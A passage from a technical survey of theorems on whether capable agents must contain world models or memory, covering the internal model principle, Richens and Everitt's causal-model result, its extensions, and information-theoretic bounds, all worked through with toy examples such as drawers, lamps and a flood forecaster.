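Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation* explains Wonham's more abstract version of the theorem, which uses only sets and functions. This version treats the controller and its environment as one deterministic system that has settled into a set of good states it never leaves. The theorem has two main conditions. The feedback condition is that, while the system is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its own current state. The detectability condition is that any two different good states of the joint system eventually lead to different controller states.

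Suppose two different joint states contained the same controller state. By the feedback condition, the controller would go through the same sequence of states from both, forever, which contradicts detectability. Each controller state must therefore belong to exactly one joint state, and anyone who knew the correspondence could work out the environment's present and future from the controller alone.

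A commenter objected that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. Harwood replied that this sounded about right, and that the substance lay in the claim that the conditions hold naturally when a controller is doing its job. He prefers to read detectability as a rule for labelling the environment, under which we merge any states that make no difference to the controller. In the greenhouse, the bolted shutter never changes, so this rule merges all weather into a single state, and the shutter "models" a world with only that state.

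The correspondence doesn't require the controller to influence the environment or even receive information from it. In *seven ways to improve the internal model principle*, Harwood imagines a clock in Aberystwyth and another in Brighton, both showing the right time. Each counts as a model of the other, but moving the hands of one doesn't affect the other.

He also retells an example from Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024). The waves reaching a beach alternate hourly between high and low. The first wave either throws a radioactive rock far up the beach or drags it down to the seabed, and the rock stays there. The rock's position shows whether the first wave was high, and its declining radioactivity shows how many hours have passed, so together they determine whether the current wave is high or low. The rock meets the theorem's conditions, although it controls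 nothing. Thobani concludes that neither this principle nor the good regulator theorem is evidence that agents need internal models. On his account, a model must make predictions that represent things in the target system, in a form that an agent can use.

Even a controller that really controls something could meet the conditions with a lookup table. If the waves always had the same height, the crane could step through a list of six corrections, pausing whenever the load moved until the list and the waves were in step. Its position in the list would then correspond exactly to the phase of the wave.

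The principle draws a conclusion about the controller's internal states, but it again relies heavily on a structural premise, that the controller runs on its own while the system is on target. It also requires the final error to be exactly zero. The heater with k = 99 contains no copy of anything and leaves an error of only 0.1 degrees. Wonham acknowledges that error feedback alone can make the final error small, but only if it responds strongly to small errors. Harwood doubts that the on-target premise suits agents in general, because a system can keep adjusting to observations while it stays within the good states, and many real controllers do. He adds that the theorem covers only the good states, whereas a system that steers the world towards its goal also needs information about the bad ones.

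*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) compares the controller's copy with a Bayesian filter, which revises its beliefs about a hidden state as observations arrive. It proves that any controller with an internal model in the control theorists' sense can also be interpreted as a filter that tracks which states are possible. This filter is very limited, because its beliefs change with time but never in response to observations. Wentworth's regulator has the opposite limitation, since its memory depends entirely on its observations but the state it tracks never changes. Harwood suggests trying to combine the two approaches, so that a system would have to model how its environment changes while also responding to random events that no fixed rule could predict.

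## World models: agents that adapt to changed environments

The crane controller holds its load still only while the waves keep their six-second period, because its rule contains that period. A system that could cope with any change in the waves would presumably need more information about them. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that does well under a large enough family of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Whether such agents need a causal model had been an open question, because some deep learning systems adapt to many new tasks without any explicit causal reasoning, and they might be relying on some other kind of regularity.

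### Causal networks and interventions

A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depends only on its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any combination of values:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ).

Suppose it rains on a quarter of nights. A riverside path is flooded on 90% of mornings after rain and on 30% of other mornings. The network has one arrow, from rain to flooding.

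An intervention sets a variable from outside, so do(path = flooded) means that someone forces the path to be flooded. The network is causal if we can predict the result of any intervention by removing the forced variable's table from the product and leaving the other tables unchanged. Seeing a flooded path raises the chance that it rained from 25% to 50%, but flooding the path with a hose leaves it at 25%. A network with the arrow reversed could match all the frequencies observed without intervention, but it would give the wrong chance of rain after someone used the hose.

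A distribution shift is a change in these probabilities between the environment where a system learned and the one where it has to perform. Richens and Everitt model shifts as local interventions, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as making it rain every night or swapping "rain" and "no rain". A mixture is a random choice among several local interventions, with stated probabilities. Mixtures matter because, as Ceriscioli and Mohan point out in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a single fixed rule can't turn a coin that always lands heads into a fair one.

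More general interventions could give a variable new parents, but we would have to know the existing arrows to avoid creating a loop. Local interventions are possible whichever way the arrows point. They still form a large family, since we can produce any joint distribution by mixing interventions that fix every variable.

### The theorem

The agent makes one decision, perhaps after observing some of the variables, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and on the environment. Richens and Everitt represent the agent as a "policy oracle", a map that takes a description of a shift σ and returns a policy π_σ for the shifted environment. Its regret is at most δ if, for every shift σ in the family,

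expected utility of π_σ ≥ expected utility of the best policy under σ − δ.

They make two assumptions about the task. The first is that the decision does not affect any environment variable that influences the utility. They call such a task unmediated. The second is that no single policy is best under every distribution. This excludes cases like the greenhouse with the insulated shutter, where one action is always right, so the regulator has nothing to learn.

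For almost all tasks that meet these conditions, if an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the whole causal network upstream of the utility. That covers all the arrows and probabilities, including the relations between variables the agent never observes. "Almost all" means that exceptions would have probability zero if we drew the probabilities and utilities at random from a smooth distribution. An exception might be a task where a variable changes only the spread of some quantity, but the best decision depends only on that quantity's average.

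If the regret is at most δ, we can recover an approximate network. The upper bound on the error in each probability is zero at δ = 0 and grows linearly with δ when δ is small. The recovered network may also miss some arrows that represent weak causal influences.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that the causal network is enough to work out optimal policies for every shift and for any utility function over the same variables. If the network's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the error.

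### Reading a probability off a decision

The proof works by asking the agent about pairs of interventions mixed in different proportions. Suppose an agent has to forecast whether the path will be dry or flooded, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It sees neither the rain nor the path, but we tell it about any shift. (The flooding probabilities come from an example of Ceriscioli and Mohan's.)

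We first tell the agent that someone has prevented rain. The path is then dry with probability 0.7, so the agent forecasts "dry". We don't know the 0.7, and the forecast shows only that the number is above a half. Next we describe a mixture. With probability q someone prevents rain, and with probability 1 − q someone floods the path with a hose. The two forecasts have expected scores of

- "dry": 0.7q
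- "flooded": 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q.

At q = 1 the best forecast is "dry", and at q = 0 it is "flooded". The two are equally good when 1.4q = 1, so a zero-regret agent switches forecasts at q = 5/7. If p is the unknown probability, the switch comes at q = 1/(2p), so we can calculate p = 0.7 from a switch at 5/7.

In general, suppose the better decision under the shift we are studying has an expected utility g higher than the alternative under that shift, but h lower in the situation we have forced. The agent then switches decisions at q = h/(g + h). We know h from the utility function and observe q, so we can solve for g, which depends on the unknown probability. Here h = 1 and g = 0.4.

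Two more experiments complete the network.

| Shift we study | Agent's forecast | Mixed with | Switch at | What we learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone prevents rain | Dry | Forced flood | q = 5/7 | Dry with probability 0.7 after no rain |
| Someone makes it rain | Flooded | Forced dry path | q = 5/9 | Flooded with probability 0.9 after rain |
| No change | Dry | Forced flood | q = 10/11 | Dry with probability 0.55 overall |

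The first two rows give different chances of flooding, so rain must influence the path. If the path influenced rain instead, forcing rain would not change the best forecast. The third row then gives the chance of rain, r, because 0.7(1 − r) + 0.1r = 0.55 only if r = 0.25.

The full proof repeats this for larger networks. It starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and moves upstream, fixing every variable outside the current path. If a variable has more than two values, a local intervention can merge all but one of them, so each query again has a single unknown.

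An imperfect agent might switch a little early or late. If its regret is at most 0.05, it can change its forecast anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, and we would estimate the probability as somewhere between 0.67 and 0.74. If its regret is at most 0.01, our estimate would be between 0.693 and 0.707. If rain had a much weaker effect, reducing the chance of a dry path only from 0.70 to 0.67, an agent with a regret of 0.05 could switch at the same mixture with and without rain, and we would have no evidence for an arrow between rain and the state of the path.

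Richens and Everitt also ran the procedure on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables, and showed that it could recover the network from the agents' decisions alone.

### How much the assumptions carry

The theorem is much closer to the conjecture than the good regulator theorem is, because it allows some regret and has a substantial conclusion about the environment. But that conclusion depends heavily on several of its assumptions.

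The agent has to cope with every shift in the family, including shifts to variables it can't see. If we test the forecaster only on interventions that act on the path, it can score perfectly by knowing the 55% chance that the path is dry and nothing about rain. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer shifts to have learned part of the network, but they don't prove how much. The proof also requires the agent to do well when we hide some of its observations. Richens and Everitt count hiding an observation as a local intervention, but *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post written during Altair's fellowship programme, disputes that. Fixing an observed variable at a constant value would also change everything else the variable influences, whereas hiding it affects only the agent.

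To recover the network, we have to know the utility function. If a correct forecast of flooding were worth 2 points instead of 1, a switch at q = 5/7 would mean that the path is dry with probability 0.93 after a night without rain. The theorem therefore can't be used to find the represented objective, since it assumes that we already know what the agent is trying to achieve. The recovered network is also written in the variables that the questioner chose, and the agent might divide up the world differently.

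The most unusual assumption is that the agent knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes the result stronger, because an agent that performs well without being told could also be told and ignore the information. Whatever is necessary for informed agents is therefore necessary for uninformed ones too. This is correct, but there may be no uninformed agents that perform well enough for it to apply to. If nobody tells our forecaster about the shift, it has to make the same forecast when someone has forced the path to be dry as when someone has flooded it, so its regret is at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. As with the box that had two buttons and a light, no policy can do well in every possible environment if it gets no evidence about which one it is in.

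Telling the agent about the shift also gives it some of the knowledge it needs. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. If the treatment is a variable in the network, the doctor is told only that everyone has had it, and must already know its effects. If it isn't, the description of the shift has to include what happened to each disease, and the doctor needs to know only what follows from that.

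The fellowship post objects that real agents detect changes through senses that are part of the world. The policy oracle has, in effect, an extra sense organ outside the causal network, which is why our forecaster can respond to the weather without seeing it. Other researchers have kept the definition. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies. Some work studies agents that aren't told about changes. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), the planner keeps a joint belief about the state and the domain. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Yamin, Deka and colleagues ask what such an agent has to keep in memory.

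Even with all these assumptions, the conclusion is about the agent's policy. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone who can query it enough can answer the questions the model answers. A table listing the right forecast for each description of a shift, to some fine precision, would also meet this condition. The fellowship post therefore calls the term "world model" misleading here, because it suggests that the agent reasons with a separate part that represents the world.

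### Decisions that change the world

The forecaster doesn't affect the path, so nothing it does can prevent a flood. Classification and most prediction tasks are like this, but the conjecture is about systems that steer the world. The fellowship post calls the restriction to unmediated tasks "pretty major". Richens and Everitt thought the restriction mainly simplified the proofs and expected the theorems to extend. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove such an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

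In their workshop paper on the same problem, Ceriscioli and Mohan use the example of an agent that controls a sprinkler and knows what month it is. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. The agent gains utility if the grass is wet but loses some if it uses the sprinkler.

The difficulty is that the agent's decisions now depend partly on what its own actions do. Say wet grass adds 1 to the agent's utility and running the sprinkler subtracts 0.4. We give the agent ordinary July weather with probability q and forced rain otherwise, and it stops using the sprinkler when q falls below 0.5. If the sprinkler always wets the grass, running it is worthwhile when the overall chance of a dry day is above 0.4, so ordinary July days must be dry 80% of the time. If the sprinkler works only 80% of the time, running it is worthwhile when the overall chance of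 a dry day is above 0.5, so the same switch would mean that it never rains in July.

Their algorithm, LearnCID, handles this by taking the effects of the agent's actions as given. Its user has to supply the decision's Markov blanket, which consists of the decision's direct causes, its direct effects and any other direct causes of those effects. The user also supplies the arrows between these variables and the probability tables of the direct effects. In the sprinkler example, the blanket contains every variable, so the user has to supply all the arrows and the algorithm finds only the remaining probabilities, such as the chance of rain in each month. In larger networks it can discover arrows further upstream.

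This assumption is awkward for anyone interested in the conjecture, because how the world responds to the agent's actions is the part of a world model that matters most for planning. It is also stronger than necessary in the sprinkler case. We could mix forced dry weather with an intervention that makes the grass wet regardless, and find how far the share of dry weather must fall before the agent stops using the sprinkler. The agent stops at 0.4 if the sprinkler always works and at 0.5 if it works 80% of the time, so we could also learn the sprinkler's reliability from the agent's behaviour.

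LearnCID also assumes an agent with zero regret under every mixture of local interventions. Ceriscioli and Mohan convert tasks with several decisions into tasks with a single decision, and apply the method to sequential tasks under partial observability. They also find conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover both the full network and the best policies for other agents in the same environment, even those with different goals.

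### New environments and new goals

An agent can also be general by pursuing many goals in one unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show in *General agents contain world models* that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent of this kind determines the environment's transition function. They argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

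The argument uses a state with two variables, X and Y, where X influences Y within the same time step. An agent that knows the transition function can plan for any goal. But the transition function gives only the joint probabilities of the next X and the next Y, and almost any such probabilities are compatible with either X influencing Y or Y influencing X.

For example, suppose a robot can either leave two lamps as they are or press a button that resets them. In one world, a reset turns lamp X on half the time, and lamp Y then matches X 90% of the time. In the other, a reset turns Y on half the time, and X then matches Y 90% of the time. In both worlds, a reset leaves both lamps on with probability 0.45, both off with probability 0.45, and each mixed state with probability 0.05. The transition functions are identical, so a policy that is best for a goal in one world is also best for it in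 the other.

Now suppose someone rewires lamp X so that it is always on after a reset. Lamp Y then comes on 90% of the time in the first world but only 50% in the second. If a ticket worth 1 when Y is on costs 0.7, the robot should buy it in the first world and refuse it in the second. To choose correctly, the robot has to know which lamp affects the other.

This shows that the ability to pursue every goal doesn't guarantee the ability to adapt. In the other direction, Richens and Everitt's theorems imply that an agent with optimal policies for all shifts under a single goal has enough information to work out optimal policies for other goals, because its policies determine the network, which suffices for any utility function. However, the theorems being compared cover different settings. Richens and Everitt's original result excludes decisions that affect the relevant variables, while the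 goal-based result depends on them. Richens and colleagues also note that the transition function contains some causal information, about the effects of actions, and they leave open exactly how much causal knowledge goal-directed agents need.

The lamp example also shows why training on more of the same data may not produce an agent that adapts. A system that has only observed the lamps can't determine which world it is in, however much data it has, so it can't guarantee low regret after the rewiring. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of adapting to new data. Some information from the changed environment can be enough to identify the world. If someone rewires lamp Y to come on 90% of the time, lamp X will come on more often only in the world where Y drives X.

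## World models: agents that can pursue many goals

The robot with the two lamps could pursue any goal in its world without knowing which lamp affected the other, but it did need to know how often a reset led to each combination of lamps. Richens and colleagues prove that any agent capable enough across many goals must have this kind of knowledge. Their result bears on an old dispute in robotics. In 1991 Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without representing its surroundings. Many capable systems have since come from "model-free" training, which never explicitly trains a system to predict its environment. Richens and colleagues wanted to know whether such systems can become generally capable without learning how the world works, or whether they learn it anyway.

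### Goals and failure rates

The environment in the theorem is a Markov decision process without a reward function. It has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions.

A sub-goal specifies a set of acceptable states or actions and whether one must occur now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, and its depth, n, is the length of the list. If the agent misses a sub-goal that was due at the next step, the whole sequence fails. An either-or goal contains several sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its dock. This goal consists of two sequences, each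 of depth 3.

The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The limit on its failure rate, δ, means that on every goal of depth n or less it must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible policy.

Richens and colleagues count any estimate of the transition function with a bounded error as a world model. Their theorem is that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

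|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with a probability of 0.35 and an agent with δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.17 at depth 20 and 0.05 at depth 200. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, as the sum of a term proportional to δ/√n and a term proportional to 1/n.

Even a poor agent reveals a lot about its environment if it can handle deep enough goals. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 for the same transition, we need a goal depth of 183 if the agent is perfect and 1,821 if it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy.

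The theorem also limits what agents can do in worlds that are hard to learn. If nobody could estimate the 0.35 to within 0.1, for example, no agent of this kind could guarantee a failure rate below 54% at depth 100, because we could use its policy to get an estimate that accurate.

### Reading a probability off a bet

The proof describes a procedure for recovering the transition probabilities. Imagine a robot that can pull the handle of a stiff drawer, which opens with probability 0.35. We don't know this number, but we can give the robot a goal and watch its first action. The goal is to do one of two things:

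- turn left now, and then have the drawer open at most k times in the next 20 pulls;
- turn right now, and then have it open more than k times in the next 20 pulls.

Between pulls, the robot closes the drawer and goes back to the handle, with no time limit. Formally, the goal includes 2^20 (about a million) sequences, one for every possible order of successes and failures. Each sequence has 41 sub-goals, one for the turn and two for each pull.

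The robot places its bet by turning, and nothing it does afterwards can change how often the drawer opens. The best chance of winning each bet is therefore a sum of binomial probabilities. To prove this, Richens and colleagues imagine an extra action that takes the robot straight back to the handle. An extra action can't make the best policy worse, so the robot's best chance with it is an upper limit on its chance without it. The robot can reach this limit without the extra action, because it can keep trying to get back to the handle and will eventually succeed with probability 1.

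| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Failure rate of the worse bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.69 |

An agent with δ = 0.2 must take the better bet in all of these rows. It bets on "more than 6" and then on "at most 7", so its choice flips at k = 7. Dividing by the number of pulls gives an estimate of 7/20 = 0.35. This is exactly right, but only by luck, because a perfect agent would flip at 7 for any probability between about 0.33 and 0.38. An agent with δ = 0.5 could flip at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.30, 0.35 or 0.40.

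With 200 pulls, an agent with δ = 0.2 has to flip at 69, 70 or 71, so the estimate is between 0.345 and 0.355. The theorem's guarantee is looser, because it has to hold for every probability and failure rate. In general, N pulls require a depth of 2N + 1, and the bound becomes

√( P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ)) ),

which is 0.12 for 20 pulls and 0.04 for 200.

In the general argument, whichever bet the agent chooses must have at least (1 − δ) times the other's chance of winning. At the flip, the chances of at most k successes and of at least k successes must therefore both be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is about 0.44 for δ = 0.2. This keeps k near the median number of successes. Chebyshev's inequality then limits how far k can be from the average, NP, and dividing that limit by N gives the bound.

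Here k serves the same purpose as the mixing proportion did for the forecaster. The questioner must know which states and actions exist to phrase the goals, but doesn't need to see inside the agent.

Only a small set of goals matters. For 20 pulls of the drawer, there are about 20 bets to ask about, and a binary search needs only five of them. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

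Rare events can be missing from the recovered model. With 20 pulls, if the drawer opens less than about 3.4% of the time, even a perfect agent should always bet on "at most 0", as it would if the drawer were locked. With 200 pulls, the threshold falls to about 0.35%. Richens and colleagues accept that imperfect agents, or agents limited to some depth, need not learn every unlikely transition.

### How demanding the premise is

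Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find this class of goals unnatural because succeeding at them amounts to modelling the individual transition probabilities. The objection has some force, since asking a robot to bet on how often a drawer will open is close to asking it for the probability. A household robot might tidy, cook and fetch things very reliably but bet badly, and it would then not satisfy the theorem's premise. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of simple tasks would also be enough, and suggest looking for them.

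The robot also has to commit to its bet with its first action, before it has pulled the drawer even once. A robot that had never seen the drawer but would work out its behaviour after a few pulls would be a good agent by most standards, yet it could achieve a low failure rate only by luck. The theorem therefore concerns agents that already have the knowledge they need. As with the forecaster, which had to be told about the shift, the premise leaves out agents that have to learn as they act.

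Depth alone doesn't require an agent to learn anything. If every sub-goal only had to be achieved "eventually", an agent that moved at random would achieve every possible goal with probability 1, because it would keep revisiting every state until it had achieved all the sub-goals. The proof relies on the sub-goals due at the next step, which the agent has only one chance to achieve on each pull. The goals also have no overall deadline, so the robot's route back to the handle doesn't show how well it plans.

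The theorem also relies on the assumption that the agent can always get back to any state. If the handle might break off for good, the robot may never complete its 20 pulls. Many real-world actions are irreversible, and the theorem doesn't cover worlds that contain them.

The algorithm recovers the true probabilities only because the agent does well in the real environment. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that does well according to its own model, and the same procedure then recovers that model. If the robot mistakenly believed that the drawer opened 60% of the time, its choice would flip at 12, revealing that belief. In the real environment, its bet on "more than 11" would fail about 98% of the time. *World Models in Pieces* (2026), which uses the same definitions, constructs an alternative world in which an agent's poor performance makes sense.

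The agent's bets alone don't show whether its model is true, so you also have to check its success rate. Even with that check, the theorem shows only that the policy contains the information in the model, and a large enough lookup table with a row for each goal and history would contain it too.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound gives no information at depth 1, because it divides by n − 1. A second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that agents with only immediate goals don't need a world model, so this is not just a failure of the proof. The theorem covers agents that are optimal for every goal due immediately after their first action, with no guarantee beyond that. No procedure can use such an agent's policy to narrow down the probability of any single transition, which could still be anything from 0 to 1.

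The proof considers worlds in which every action has the same effect. No action is then better than any other, so every policy is optimal for immediate goals. This holds whatever the shared probabilities are, so any policy we observe is compatible with any value of the probability we want to know.

For example, suppose one lever releases a ball 60% of the time and another 30% of the time. An agent that wants a ball at the next step pulls the first lever, but it would do the same if the chances were 6% and 3%. To act optimally, it only has to know which lever is better.

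We can infer from the choice that the first lever is at least as good as the second, which rules out many pairs of probabilities, such as 10% for the first and 90% for the second. But we can't bound either probability separately, since each could still take any value for some value of the other. An agent can therefore need to know something about its environment without needing a world model in the theorem's sense.

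### The experiment

Richens and colleagues also tested whether their method works on agents that violate the premise. They generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state could lead to at most five different states. Each agent learned a transition model from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour and then planned with it. They trained ten agents for each amount of data and used a simplified version of the recovery algorithm, which had access only to the agents' choices.

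Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. But the average failure rate was often low. Richens and colleagues measured competence by the greatest goal depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 4%. As this depth increased, the average error in the recovered model fell roughly as one over the square root of the depth, as the worst-case bound would suggest.

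With goals of depth 600, the average error fell from 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000. Deeper goals reduced the error much less. For the agents with the most data, it fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100 and then hardly changed.

The algorithm was probably recovering the agents' own models, mistakes included. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so a random walk of 500 steps samples each about five times, and one of 10,000 steps samples each about 100 times. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, estimating it from five samples gives an average error of about 0.13, and from 100 samples about 0.03. Both are close to the errors in the recovered models.

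The experiment is therefore good evidence that the algorithm can extract a model from an agent that has one, but it doesn't show that model-free training produces one, since the agents had explicit models from the start. The experiment also used a small, fully observed world. Some theorems assume a bound on average regret instead of worst-case regret, and these also have implications for what an agent must keep in memory.

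### Agents that randomise and agents that can't see

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never makes random choices and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent that randomises can avoid committing to either bet. If the robot tosses a coin to decide which way to turn, it wins exactly half the time, whatever k is. The better bet wins at most 100% of the time, so the robot's failure rate on these goals is at most 1/2, even though it knows nothing about the drawer. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 1/2. He looks for the value of k at which the agent switches from putting at least half of its probability on "more than k" to favouring "at most k".

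In his example, the transition probability is again 0.35, there are 20 tries, and δ is 0.2. The agent has to favour "more than k" up to k = 5 and "at most k" from k = 8. At k = 6 and k = 7 it can favour either, and at k = 6 it can choose the worse bet with a probability of up to 70%. The estimate could therefore be 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35, whereas the agent that never randomised had to switch bets at one particular k.

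The general bound is looser too. With L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the error after N tries is at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N.

This gives 0.23 for 20 tries and 0.06 for 200, compared with 0.12 and 0.04 for an agent that doesn't randomise. For any fixed δ below 1/2, the error still tends to zero as the number of tries grows. An agent that randomises therefore still has to learn the probabilities, though it can know them less accurately at any given depth.

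Cifuentes then proves the same bound for agents that don't see the full state. Surprisingly, it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no deadline. A blind robot can place its bet and then wander at random, and with probability 1 it will eventually pull the handle of the closed drawer 20 times. It wins as often as a robot that can see, so it needs knowledge only to place the right bet.

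The goals refer to real states of the world, but the agent has only its observations, so Cifuentes warns that an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. The blind robot might win its bet and never find out. It also couldn't have learned the odds from experience, because it can't tell whether the drawer has opened. Someone would have to build the probability into the robot, or the robot would have to guess well.

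Cifuentes suggests phrasing the goals in terms of observations instead. The blind robot could then be optimal without knowing anything about the drawer, since nothing it did would affect what it observed. It is an open question which transition probabilities can still be recovered from agents that see only part of the world. He also expects that the theorem could fail if goals had a time penalty, because random wandering would no longer be good enough. Both changes would make the premise more realistic, so we can't conclude much about ordinary agents with limited senses from the current theorem.

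### Two sequences instead of a million

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The width of a goal is the number of sequences it offers, so the bet on 20 pulls has a width of about a million. He shows that goals of width 2 are enough.

These goals make the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. In the drawer example, we might ask the robot to bet on either r openings in a row or 20 failures in a row. The chances are 0.35^r and 0.65^20, so a perfect agent bets on the openings up to r = 8 and on the failures from r = 9. This switch implies that the probability of opening is between 0.346 and 0.365, a narrower range than the original bets give with the same number of pulls.

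With n tries, the new goals give an error of order (log n)/n, even for an imperfect agent with δ below 1/2, while the original bound for an imperfect agent shrinks only as 1/√n. The improvement comes from the fact that each extra opening in the run makes the run almost three times less likely, so an agent that misjudges the odds by 20% still switches within one place of the right point. For a perfect agent, the original bets already have an error of order 1/n, so the new goals don't reduce the error for large n.

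The set of goals is also much smaller. The number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, but the number of width 2 grows only exponentially, and the proof uses a number of them proportional to n. Richens and colleagues had used similar goals in their experiment, though they thought these gave weaker error bounds.

However, the premise becomes strange in a different way, because the agent has to choose well between two things that will almost certainly not happen. With 20 failures in the drawer example, the best possible chance of success is about 1 in 4,400 at r = 8. With 200 failures, it is about 1 in 10^37. Because δ compares the agent with the best policy, the agent still has to satisfy the bound on goals that no policy will achieve in practice. No test could measure its failure rate on them, and training by trial and error would never reward it for choosing correctly.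 With the original bets, the better option wins at least half the time, so we could check the premise by letting the robot try.

### How much one goal reveals

All of these results require an agent with many goals. Harwood and Faustino, with Altair, ask how much we can learn from an agent that maximises a single reward function. Their agent is optimal, never randomises and chooses its action from the current state alone. The reward depends on the state and must not be the same in every state. The agent can maximise the total reward over a fixed number of steps, the discounted reward over an unlimited future or the average reward over time.

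Before observing the policy, we treat every possible transition function as equally likely. Observing the optimal policy then gives us exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. One bit is the amount we learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

The result comes from counting policies. With three states and two actions, there are 2³ = 8 policies. For any two of them, swapping the effects of the two actions in every state where the policies differ gives another possible world, in which the second policy does exactly as well as the first did in the original. The two worlds are equally likely under the uniform prior, so all eight policies are equally likely to be optimal. Ties for the best policy have probability zero, so each policy is optimal with probability 1/8, and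 learning which one is optimal gives three bits of information.

In a world of 20 states and 5 actions, like the one in the experiment, the policy gives about 46 bits of information about the environment. The transition function has 1,900 independent probabilities, so this is about a fortieth of a bit for each. A single-goal agent can therefore be optimal while its policy reveals very little about the environment. But a list of n choices among m actions can hold at most n log₂ m bits, and the policy reaches that limit under this prior, so all the information in it is about the environment.

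If the agent could start in any state, the amount is the same whether it looks one step ahead or plans for ever. This doesn't contradict the theorem about immediate goals, as the two levers show. Suppose we start by thinking that each lever's chance of releasing a ball is equally likely to take any value. Learning that the first lever is better gives us one bit and raises our estimate of its chance from 1/2 to 2/3, but doesn't exclude any value. The greater accuracy in the 2025 theorem comes from having many goals, because each goal produces a different set of choices to learn from.

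Harwood and colleagues show that the prior doesn't have to be uniform, as long as relabelling the actions leaves it unchanged. A prior that meets this condition still can't include most of what we know about real actions. For example, if we already expect braking to slow a car more than accelerating does, we learn less than one bit from seeing that the best policy brakes at a red light. Any prior that spreads its probability smoothly over all transition functions also gives zero probability to worlds with impossible transitions, such as the corridor, where the robot can't jump from cell 1 to cell 5.

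The paper leaves several extensions open, including policies that randomise or use memory, environments with hidden states, and rewards that depend on actions. The most important extension for the agent-like structure conjecture is to policies that are only nearly optimal. Many policies might come within δ of the best in the same world, so we could learn much less from seeing which one the agent follows, and we might learn nothing if δ is large enough to admit every policy. Harwood and colleagues ask whether the information can be bounded in terms of δ, but they don't yet have an answer. They would also like a version based on algorithmic information, which measures the lengths of programs and could compare a particular policy with a particular world without a prior over environments.

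## Memory: agents that see only part of their environment

The theorems about agents that see the full state of their world constrain only the policy. When part of the state is hidden, correct behaviour can also constrain the agent's memory. The robot in the dark corridor reads "wall" at both ends, so if it acts correctly at each, its memory must differ between them.

Let M = f(h) be what the agent remembers of its history h, and suppose it chooses actions using only M and its goal. If two histories require different actions for the same goal and the agent acts correctly after both, f must give them different values. This result constrains the agent's internal structure, but only in which histories its memory must distinguish.

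Control theorists have long known that a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the history, is enough for optimal action. That doesn't show that a good agent needs anything like one. Two papers from 2026 address whether it does, and both allow the agent to make some mistakes.

### Regret and the wrong bet

Nayebi reduces prediction to a choice between two bets, as Richens and colleagues did with the drawer. Suppose bet L wins with probability u_L and bet R with probability u_R, and let w be the probability that the agent picks the worse one. Its failure rate is then

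δ = w |u_L − u_R| / max(u_L, u_R).

If exactly one of the two bets must win, this depends only on the margin m, the distance between u_L and 1/2:

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

At odds of 80 to 20, the margin is 0.3 and δ = 0.75w, so an agent with a failure rate of 3% picks the wrong side 4% of the time. At odds of 51 to 49, an agent with the same failure rate could pick the wrong side about three-quarters of the time. Low regret therefore constrains the agent only on bets that aren't close. For bets with a margin of at least γ, w is at most δ/c, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). Because w is a probability, the lemma covers agents that randomise.

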